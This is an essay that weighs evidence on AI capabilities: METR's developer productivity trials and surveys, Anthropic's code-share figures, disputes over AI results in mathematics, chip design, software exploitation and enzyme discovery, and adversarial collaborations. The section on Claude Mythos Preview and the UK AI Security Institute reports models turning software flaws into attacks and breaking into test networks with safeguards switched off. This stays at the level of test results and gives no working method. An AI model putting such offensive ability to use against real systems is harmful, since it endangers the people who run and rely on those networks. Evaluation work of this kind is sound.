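METR started another trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial ran into trouble because more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

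When METR surveyed the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

The tasks were still randomly assigned, so the comparison was fair for the tasks that developers submitted and finished, but it did not cover the rest. For example, if AI saved 4% of the time on submitted tasks and 50% on the tasks that developers held back, and the held-back tasks made up a fifth of their work, the trial would show a saving of 4%, while the saving across all the work would be about 13%.

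The two new estimates were:

| Developers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had grown since early 2025. It thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved, because the people and tasks missing from the data were probably those AI would have helped most.

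That reasoning assumes that developers know which of their tasks AI speeds up, although the 2025 trial had just shown that they misjudged whether it sped them up at all. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, gives the assumption some support. It found that AI cut task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. But TFD reports no uncertainty intervals, and chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference.

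TFD also tried a rough scenario in which half of the relevant work was missing and had gains near the top of the observed range, which gave a time saving of 20%. This is better read as a generous scenario than as a corrected estimate, because TFD deliberately favoured large speedups and METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

METR also relied on conversations with participants when it judged that developers were probably getting more out of AI by early 2026. The 2025 trial had shown that such testimony is unreliable on this point. Developers' refusals to work without AI are somewhat better evidence, because these developers gave up paid work to keep their tools. But they might also have refused because AI makes the work more pleasant.

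Time had also become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some told METR they did not know how to report those hours.

### Misreading the minus sign

In METR's 2025 trial, developers took an estimated 19% more time when using AI, but the ten of the original 16 who returned for a later study took an estimated 18% less. METR described the new result as "a speedup of -18%", which can be misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, incorrectly describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged" from the 2025 trial. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in forty times. Something probably had changed, although the ten returning developers may not be typical of the original 16.

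Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes the opposite mistake. Posts claimed that METR's new research showed an 18% productivity boost, although METR had said the data was too unreliable for a good estimate. Their wording was also slightly off, because taking 18% less time per task means doing about 22% more tasks per hour.

Even careful writers use different signs for a slowdown. Denicola gives the interval for the 2025 trial as −40% to −2%, where negative means slower. To interpret these percentages, a reader needs to know whether they describe time or speed and which direction counts as positive.

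### What programmers believed in 2026

As trials became harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work was with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

The gap makes sense because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needed one, little time was really saved. METR (2026) found the same problem when it studied 5,305 records of its own staff's work with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each job would have taken by hand, and by those estimates the seven staff members worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these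 jobs. METR treats those numbers as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

There are also reasons to doubt the survey answers. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group, though they might have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer.

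The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. The respondents had different jobs from the developers, so their recollection could be right, but they had no better way to measure the difference than the developers did.

### What Anthropic's code figures measure

Anthropic's own figures are far larger. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company can sell shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. According to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, an amended version reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. It also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average.

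Companies are legally liable for serious misstatements in these filings, so the counts are probably accurate. But Anthropic has an interest in how investors read them. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan in the filing is to have AI build better AI.

Neither figure measures time saved. Claude can write 90% of the code while engineers spend longer instructing it and checking its work than they used to spend programming, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial sometimes did. The 90% is also a share of one month's contributions, but the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes it as a share of Claude's own code.

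The two numbers are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing. If engineers now contribute 45 times as much code and people write 10% of it, each engineer writes 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. It is more likely that Claude's share is close to 98%, or that "contributions" and the amount of code are measured differently.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what an earlier Anthropic figure would imply about useful work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time on coding before AI, and that AI sped up nothing else. In a standard economic model, the gain in a researcher's total output is then:

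gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

An eightfold increase in code would therefore make a researcher nearly three times as productive if every line were as useful as before, which is probably not the case. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

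The estimate for eightfold growth changes little if coding and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. For 45-fold growth, the formula gives 6.7, but the same range of assumptions gives anything from about 4 to 12. The 45-fold figure is therefore less informative about productivity, even before any allowance for padded or barely useful code. It also uses a different baseline from the eightfold figure and counts engineers instead of contributors, so the step from 8 to 45 can't be treated as one quarter's growth.

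### From code to finished software

Economists at MIT and Wharton followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. When developers used agents that work alongside them, lines of code rose by 741% and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, by 65%. Releases of finished software rose by only 20%, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026). Lines of code grew more than eightfold, about the same as Anthropic's figure for the second quarter, so code can grow eightfold while finished products increase only a little.

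Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not carry over fully to software output. People still had to review the code, which took longer, and more of it needed revision.

Counting accepted changes isn't a reliable fix either. In June 2026 an American export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of its users with developers who had never used it. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests that developers merged into their projects within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. But more than 90% were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, which left the rate little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had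 merged 95% themselves, so a merge was weak evidence that anyone else wanted the change. The study also compares one AI model with another, so it can't show how much faster programmers are with AI than without it.

Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed, but a typical study used only five. Studies can therefore get different results because they use different measures, as well as because they test different tools. Even among field experiments that assigned AI at random, some found no significant change in merged pull requests and another found a clear increase, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout.

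### Which claim holds for whom

| Evidence | Date and tools | People | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial by Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 16 experts on large, familiar projects | Tasks took longer with AI |
| Those developers' own estimates | Same | Same | Which tasks were long, but not how much time AI saved |
| Follow-up by METR | From August 2025, including agents such as Claude Code | 57 developers willing to do some work without AI | A large slowdown had become unlikely, and the size of any speedup was unclear |
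| Survey by METR | Early 2026, various tools | 349 technical workers who chose to answer | What they believed, with value rising less than speed |
| Filing by Anthropic | July–September 2026, Claude | Anthropic's engineers | Claude wrote most of the code, and there was far more of it |

The 19% slowdown no longer applies to the tools programmers use. It still gives reason to doubt programmers' own estimates of the time they save, because even with a better model they can't see how long the job would have taken without it. Open-source developers were probably saving time by early 2026, but nobody has measured how much. At Anthropic, a gain of two or three times by mid-2026 is plausible, though it depends on how useful the extra code was. Even under Kwa's more generous assumptions, 45 times the code would mean a gain of about 12 times, and the evidence on review and releases suggests the real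 figure is well below that.

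## What settled past disputes over AI discoveries?

Unlike a gain in programmers' speed, a claimed discovery leaves something to inspect, such as a proof or a chip layout, so disputes about discoveries ought to end sooner. Disputes in mathematics mostly have ended sooner, but one about chip design is still open after five years.

### The Erdős problems

On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" because it had found a 20-year-old solution to a problem that Thomas Bloom's Erdős website still listed as open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten such problems, and then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The claim had shifted from finding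 papers to solving problems, though the evidence had not changed.

Bloom immediately called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Futurism reported. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he himself doesn't know of a solution. The older papers settled the dispute because anyone could read them, and Weil deleted the post. A month later, OpenAI's researchers put the Erdős results under the heading "Deep literature search" in a paper by Bubeck, Lupsasca and colleagues (2025).

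The mistake was in Weil's wording, so it is weak evidence about the model. Bubeck had described the first result accurately, and finding a forgotten paper is useful to a mathematician. Some critics also drew too much from the mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting fuzzier.

After the episode, a sceptic could reasonably have predicted that the next AI "solution" to an obscure Erdős problem would probably turn out to be old. That prediction mostly held over the winter. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof of Problem 333 as possibly the first that a language model had found on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake,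 his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. In January a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures that the site marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about 70% of its answers already existed. These cases come from Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

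The sceptic had much less reason to predict that AI would go on failing to prove new results. GPT-5 found its ten answers by searching, so they did not test whether it could prove anything. An executive is also about equally likely to misread a list whether AI is six months or twenty years away from proving open conjectures. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities was therefore close to 1, and the mistake should hardly have changed a sceptic's opinion about future models.

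By 4 January Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic. On 20 May, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

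Applying the winter's 70% discount to the May result would have been a serious mistake. Few people had been following Problem 333, so a solution in a 1977 paper could go unnoticed. The unit distance conjecture was one of Erdős's best-known questions, and mathematicians generally believed it was true, so an earlier published counterexample would have been famous. Nine leading mathematicians also vouched for the proof in a companion paper. Tim Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

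This time the doubters changed their position. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying to solve more because AI had made it pointless. Bloom, who had rebuked OpenAI in October, joined three other mathematicians in using related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. They didn't have to trust OpenAI, because they could read the proof. Astra's ten computer-checked proofs followed in August.

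An accurate correction can still be a poor guide to the future. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that Claude had made a real advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but none on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous question about them. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026. The puzzle failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* were also a poor guide to what came later.

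### AlphaChip

In June 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours. They described its layouts as "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on all key measures. The system places a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory, one at a time. It learns by trial and error, using a score based on the estimated length of the wiring and how crowded the layout is. The researchers also reported that it beat two older automatic methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Simulated annealing starts with a rough layout and makes many small random changes, keeping mostly those that help. RePlAce is a program from the University of California, San Diego.

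The best-known critic, the chip designer Igor Markov, objected in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that Google's paper gave results for only five sections of the company's own chips, of the many available, and none for the public designs on which researchers normally compare methods. The six-hour figure excluded the time the system had spent practising on 20 other sections. Google's paper also did not say how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. A group inside Google had also argued that well-run simulated annealing did better, but Google declined to publish the group's analysis.

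In 2023 a team at UCSD rebuilt the missing parts of Google's code, ran the system on public designs and found that older methods beat it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the team had not run the published method. They argued that leaving out the practice stage was like testing AlphaGo, Google's champion Go program, before it had ever seen a game. They had several other complaints, and the UCSD team answered most of them in a second, peer-reviewed test, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which the team has since updated.

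| Google's objection | First UCSD test | Second UCSD test |
|---|---|---|
| No practice on earlier chips | Trained from scratch | Also used the model Google released in 2024, which had practised on 20 chip sections |
| Too little computing | 26 programs gathering experience (Google used 512) | 256 programs |
| Training stopped too soon | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with failed runs repeated |
| Outdated chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

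Cheng and colleagues first ran AlphaChip on the one test chip that Google has made public and got a slightly better score than Google's own reference run, so their later results are probably not due to a faulty set-up. They then tried three designs in each of three chip technologies. In all nine cases, a commercial tool from Cadence produced wiring 9% to 34% shorter than AlphaChip's. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the nine, although AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five cases out of six.

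The older methods also used far less computing time. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900 and the commercial tool fewer than three. Goldie and colleagues had complained that the commercial software came out years after their method and might have borrowed from it. So Cheng and colleagues tried a 2019 version on one design, and it still produced wiring 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

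These results are strong evidence about the method in the 2021 paper but weaker evidence about whatever Google uses today, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out a newer option in Google's code that mixes in another placement technique.

Google's evidence concerns chips that outsiders cannot see. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive generations of Google's AI chips used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts. Google has billions of dollars at stake in those chips and would be foolish to use bad layouts to support a research paper. They also report a blind comparison in 2020 on 20 chip sections, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the tools had been equally good, AlphaChip would have won by at least 13 to 4 about once in forty times, and by at least 15 to 1 about once in four thousand. However,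 Google says that its licences for the commercial tools forbid a public comparison, so nobody outside can examine how it chose the sections or judged the winners.

Both sets of results could be correct. A system that practised on Google's chips may do well on Google's chips and badly on public designs. Google could show this by releasing some of its chip sections, which it treats as trade secrets, or it could run its current system on the public designs. Google and DeepMind did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, a 64-hour run on one of their larger designs costs about $2,100, so expense is not the obstacle. After five years of public argument, Google would have had every reason to publish good results on those designs, so its failure to publish any is some evidence that its results are not good.

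A few people changed position. Andrew Kahng of UCSD, who helped lead both replications, wrote the article that introduced Google's chip-design paper to *Nature*'s readers in 2021, and retracted that article in 2023. Google released its pre-trained model. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum, and Goldie and colleagues say its editors concluded that little needed correcting.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the methods AlphaChip was supposed to have beaten. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that his article reviewed two critical studies without disclosing that he had co-written one of them. The article's publisher has since attached a notice that it is investigating the content and disclosures. These are good reasons to discount Markov's summary, but they do not change the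 wiring lengths, which anyone with a licence for the Cadence tools can remeasure using the scripts Cheng and colleagues published.

AlphaChip very probably can produce layouts good enough for real chips, but the public evidence so far is against the larger claim that it beats the best existing methods.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from the public, saying it was dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a widely repeated result from a test on the Firefox web browser, Mythos Preview turned a flaw into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

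*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, accused commentators of repeating advertising as fact. It pointed out that the test used a copy of Firefox without some important defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. Without those flaws, Mythos Preview fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. However many times Anthropic ran the test, the 72% figure mostly measured how well the model exploited those two flaws, not how often it could attack an up-to-date browser.

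The improvement is still real. If Opus 4.6 faced the same two flaws, it almost never exploited them, while Mythos Preview did so most of the time. Comparing Mythos Preview's 4.4% with Opus 4.6's 1% would be unfair, because the 1% comes from the easier version of the test.

The essay's author also cited a report by AISLE, a security company, that much smaller, freely available models could find many of the same flaws. Readers replied that AISLE sells software built around models, so it benefits if people believe the model matters less than the software. They also objected that AISLE had shown the small models selected pieces of code and had not said how often the models raised false alarms.

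Leaving out false alarms matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a small model flags 90% of flawed functions and 30% of sound ones. Tested on only the five flawed functions, the model would look nearly perfect. Run on the whole program, it would flag four or five real flaws along with about 3,000 false ones. AISLE's defenders answered that the surrounding system is meant to filter out false alarms, and that the company had been finding flaws in well-tested software for about six months. That is a fair defence of AISLE's product, but the comparison with Mythos Preview did not test it.

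Anthropic's broader claims were hard to check because it kept unfixed flaws secret to avoid helping attackers. One reader described a partial remedy they believed Anthropic had used, in which a company publishes a short code computed from each secret report. When the company later releases the report, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that the company had the finding on the earlier date, but not that the flaw was serious.

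The best outside evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The conditions favoured the models, since the testers had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into that network.

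People who had dismissed the April announcement as pure marketing therefore had to concede that the abilities were real, and people who had repeated the 72% as a general success rate had to stop. AISLE's question of how far a small model could get inside a good system remains open. The suspicion that Anthropic was building excitement before selling shares is also unresolved, because testing the model can't reveal the company's motives.

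### The CRISPR-like enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

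Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

Mestre's complaint supports part of Anthropic's claim. If two groups arrived at the same enzymes, the enzymes are probably not an artifact of the data. Mestre disputes whether Anthropic was first and how much of the work was Claude's. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who was first. The complete instructions to the agents would show whether anyone told them which enzymes to look for, and a list of every candidate they proposed would show how many false leads people had to discard.

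A rerun by an outside team would also help. If fresh agents given the same databases and a general instruction picked out the same enzymes in several runs, the human guidance could not have mattered much. A failed rerun would be weaker evidence, because the first success might have been lucky. Neither side has had to change its position, and as of early October the enzymes' function was unknown, so nobody could yet tell how important the discovery was, whoever made it.

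### What the disputes had in common

Most of the claimed results turned out to exist. The disputes were about whether the result was new, how much of it was the AI's own work, how many attempts it took and whether anyone else could check it.

Novelty is usually the easiest of these to test, but promoters skipped the test more than once. Before announcing a solution to an obscure problem, someone can spend an afternoon searching for an older one, and GPT-5 had just proved good at such searches. Unpublished work is harder to find, and no search would have turned up the Copenhagen draft.

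The human share is harder to measure because some kinds of help matter far more than others. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they persuaded it that the problem was easier than it was. This was elicitation and supplied no mathematics. In contrast, Anthropic (2026) describes a prompt used in an AI attempt at First Proof, a set of research problems whose answers mathematicians had not yet made public. The prompt named the type of argument to try and warned that the set-up would be difficult. A model that finds the proof after such a prompt has done something impressive, but a person chose the type of argument.

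The Google and Firefox claims lacked a denominator in different ways. Google showed five chip sections, and the Firefox figure came almost entirely from two flaws. By contrast, readers could see that the DeepMind team's four new solutions came from a list of 700 conjectures.

How long each dispute lasted depended mostly on what outsiders could access. The dispute over Problem 333 took a few hours to settle because the 1977 paper was in print. OpenAI's score on FrontierMath went unchecked for four months, until outsiders could use a version of the model. The AlphaChip dispute has lasted five years because the chips that would settle it are private. Access is not enough, however, if no person reads the work. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which no person has read or ever will. A second conversation with the same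 model may well miss the first one's mistake, whereas a proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules.

### What a fair track record would need

Four famous disputes are themselves selected cases. They became famous because somebody objected loudly, so they leave out the announcements that everybody accepted and the false ones that nobody checked. Readers can learn almost nothing about how often AI companies are right by counting who won these disputes.

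Suppose companies make 100 announcements, and 80 hold up. If journalists write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and four successes and conclude that about 70% of announcements fail, when the true figure is 20%. A magazine that celebrated breakthroughs and ignored retractions would create the opposite bias.

Four cases would be too few to estimate how often companies are right, even if they were a random sample. If companies had been right in two of the four, the 95% interval for their true success rate would run from 7% to 93%. If they had been right in 30 of 40, it would run from about 59% to 87%, which is enough to distinguish a mostly reliable source from one that is right half the time.

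A fair record would start with a rule for which announcements to include, set before anyone knows how they turned out. For example, it could include every discovery that five named companies announced in a given year. The record keeper would save the exact wording on the day of each announcement, because posts disappear, as Weil's did, and because a false claim can later become true. Scientific American corrected the statement that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was false at the time but became true a few months later.

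Each announcement would also need to be split into separate claims. AlphaChip would count as a success at producing usable layouts but, on present evidence, a failure at beating the best existing methods. The enzymes would count as a real finding, with novelty and the AI's contribution unresolved. Unresolved entries have to stay on the list because dropping them would favour companies that keep their data private. Someone with no stake in the outcome should judge the claims on a date set in advance.

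Critics need a record too, because "AI can't do this" is as much a prediction as "AI has done this". A common way to compare forecasters is the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose six in ten claims hold up. An enthusiast who gives every claim a 90% chance scores 0.33. A sceptic who gives every claim 10% scores 0.49, and somebody who says 60% each time scores 0.24. To do better than that, a forecaster has to tell the good claims from the bad ones, for instance by giving a solution to an obscure Erdős problem a much lower chance of being new than a counterexample to a famous conjecture.

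## Can opponents settle a capability dispute together?

Opponents can sometimes settle a dispute sooner than a track record would if they agree on a test before either side knows the result. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and write down their predictions beforehand. The usual alternative is a string of studies, critiques and replies, like the one that followed *The Illusion of Thinking*. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained in 2003 that disputes without structure or standards were needlessly bitter and counterproductive, according to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025).

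### The procedure

Suppose Google and the UCSD researchers who criticised AlphaChip, its chip-design system, decided to run an adversarial collaboration. They would go through five steps:

1. Agree on the disputed claim. Each side first describes the other's view until the other accepts the description. "AlphaChip beats the best existing methods" is too vague to test, so they might settle on "AlphaChip produces shorter wiring than Cadence's commercial tool on most chip sections that it has not practised on".
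2. Write down each side's prediction, and the result that would change its mind. Google might predict that AlphaChip will win 70% of the comparisons, and the critics 30%.
3. Design the test together. Each side could contribute ten chip sections, and they would have to agree on the computing time, the software versions and how much practice AlphaChip gets.
4. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust, who settles arguments about the design and can analyse the results without knowing which system made which layout.
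5. Publish the result, whatever it is.

The written predictions determine in advance how strongly each possible result would favour either side. If AlphaChip won 14 of the 20 comparisons, the result would be about 880 times as probable under Google's prediction as under the critics'. Twelve wins would favour Google's prediction by about 30 to 1, and ten would favour neither side.

In *severity and adversarial collaborations*, Mayo quotes an argument that opponents make good testers because each is strongly motivated to find flaws in the other's predictions. Capability tests also require effort to help the system succeed. A critic working alone has little reason to spend days looking for a prompt that works, and a vendor working alone has little reason to look for tasks on which the system fails, but a joint team has someone motivated to do each.

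### From goal setting to political beliefs

Latham, Erez and Locke published an early example in 1988. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained conflicting results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals than when someone else sets them. They designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the neutral third party. Much of the conflict arose because Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for the goals they assigned, while Erez's had simply told people what to do.

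In 2001 Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter between Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman had shown that people given a description of a woman often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the mistake would disappear if the question asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. In their joint experiments, the wording mattered, but the mistake did not disappear in general.

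Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock later co-founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which helps scholars set up such studies (Unsafe Science, *Adversarial Collaborations*). The project helped fund *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports two studies with 6,181 Americans that tested whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither group are less willing to change their beliefs in response to evidence. An earlier paper from the same collaboration had the subtitle "The Answer Depends on the Question".

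Working with an opponent can also produce a better test than either side had before. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* describes a collaboration between two teams that disagreed about whether some people are overconfident in general. Confidence is hard to separate from skill because people who are good at a task have reason to be confident, so the teams invented tasks in which success was apparently random and skill could not explain differences in confidence. Among 942 Americans, those who were more confident on one such task tended to be more confident on the others.

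### Who changed their mind

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) lists 17 papers from 1988 to 2024 found in a search for every published example, including two that were nearly finished at the time. The researchers contacted 87 participants, and 29 people from 13 projects replied.

Ten respondents said that at least one side had changed its beliefs, seven said neither had, and twelve gave a more complicated answer, such as that the study had shown when each side's theory holds. None said that the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues don't know of any adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat.

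Three of the 29 were arbiters. If the other 26 were a random sample, up to about 11% of participants could privately think they had lost, even though none of the 26 admitted it. But the sample isn't random. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and people who expect their theory to fail may avoid such projects. Isch and colleagues also have an interest in the method, since two of them, Clark and Tetlock, founded the programme that promotes it.

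Most participants said their joint study was better than their usual work, and none said it was worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. Several had become more sceptical of their field after seeing how easily researchers can design an experiment to support their own argument.

Participants recommended choosing opponents carefully and signing an agreement beforehand, including a promise to publish the results whichever theory wins. They also recommended including junior researchers, who have less invested in the old theories. Arbiters sometimes had to separate the two sides into different email threads. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition each subject had been in.

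Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, arguing that such projects are rare, do not overcome the participants' biases and often reach indecisive conclusions. The survey supports much of that description. But it may be wrong to judge these projects by whether the original opponents change their minds. When Latham and Erez found that their experimenters had assigned goals differently, outsiders learned why the studies conflicted, regardless of what either of them went on to believe.

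The method also works less well when theories are loosely defined. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* discusses large collaborations between proponents of rival theories of consciousness. These projects take years and cost millions, and they may not eliminate any theory, because researchers can revise a theory after a bad result. Each project can test only a few of the more than two dozen theories.

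*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on one of these collaborations, points out that researchers need experiments about which every theory makes a prediction, so they may compromise on a test that is peripheral to all the theories. An AI company and its critics could likewise agree on a benchmark because both can predict the score, even though they disagree about whether the system can do a job.

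### A dispute about faces in a crowd

One successful collaboration between opponents, from June 2026, began with a disagreement about perception. People tend to overestimate how common rare items are, such as blue marbles among red ones or faces from one ethnic group among faces from another. A 2022 paper reported that people overestimate even more when the rare faces belong to an ethnic minority in their own society.

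Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, objected that this extra conclusion depended on a single experiment with White American observers, who had overestimated rare African American faces more than rare White ones. When all the observers come from the same kind of society, this difference could be due either to the groups' positions in that society or to something about the faces.

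The two camps then worked together on a new test, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The team included Tetlock and Mellers, the psychologist who had been the arbiter in 2001. Large language models extracted and organised the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans before collecting data.

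The experiments varied which ethnic group was rare in the display and which was the minority in the participants' communities. If the faces themselves caused the effect, people would overestimate the same group more in every community, whereas if social position caused it, that group would change with the community. People overestimated a rare group more when it was also a minority where they lived, so social position made a difference. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

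This is good evidence that opponents can agree on a narrow question, but weak evidence that AI helped them do it, because Mellers and colleagues had no comparison group that used ordinary adversarial collaboration or some other method. The camps had agreed to cooperate and the experiments had clear results, so the two sides might have converged without the AI tool. The tool may have made it easier to start by turning years of argument into a list of claims that both sides could check, but only a comparison could show this.

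Other researchers also don't have to accept what two camps agree on. Another group explains the overestimation of minorities with a model in which people pull their estimates towards an expected figure somewhere below 50%. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* disputes this, reporting that when a minority made up 45% of the faces, people's average estimates were above 50%, which the model cannot produce.

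### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

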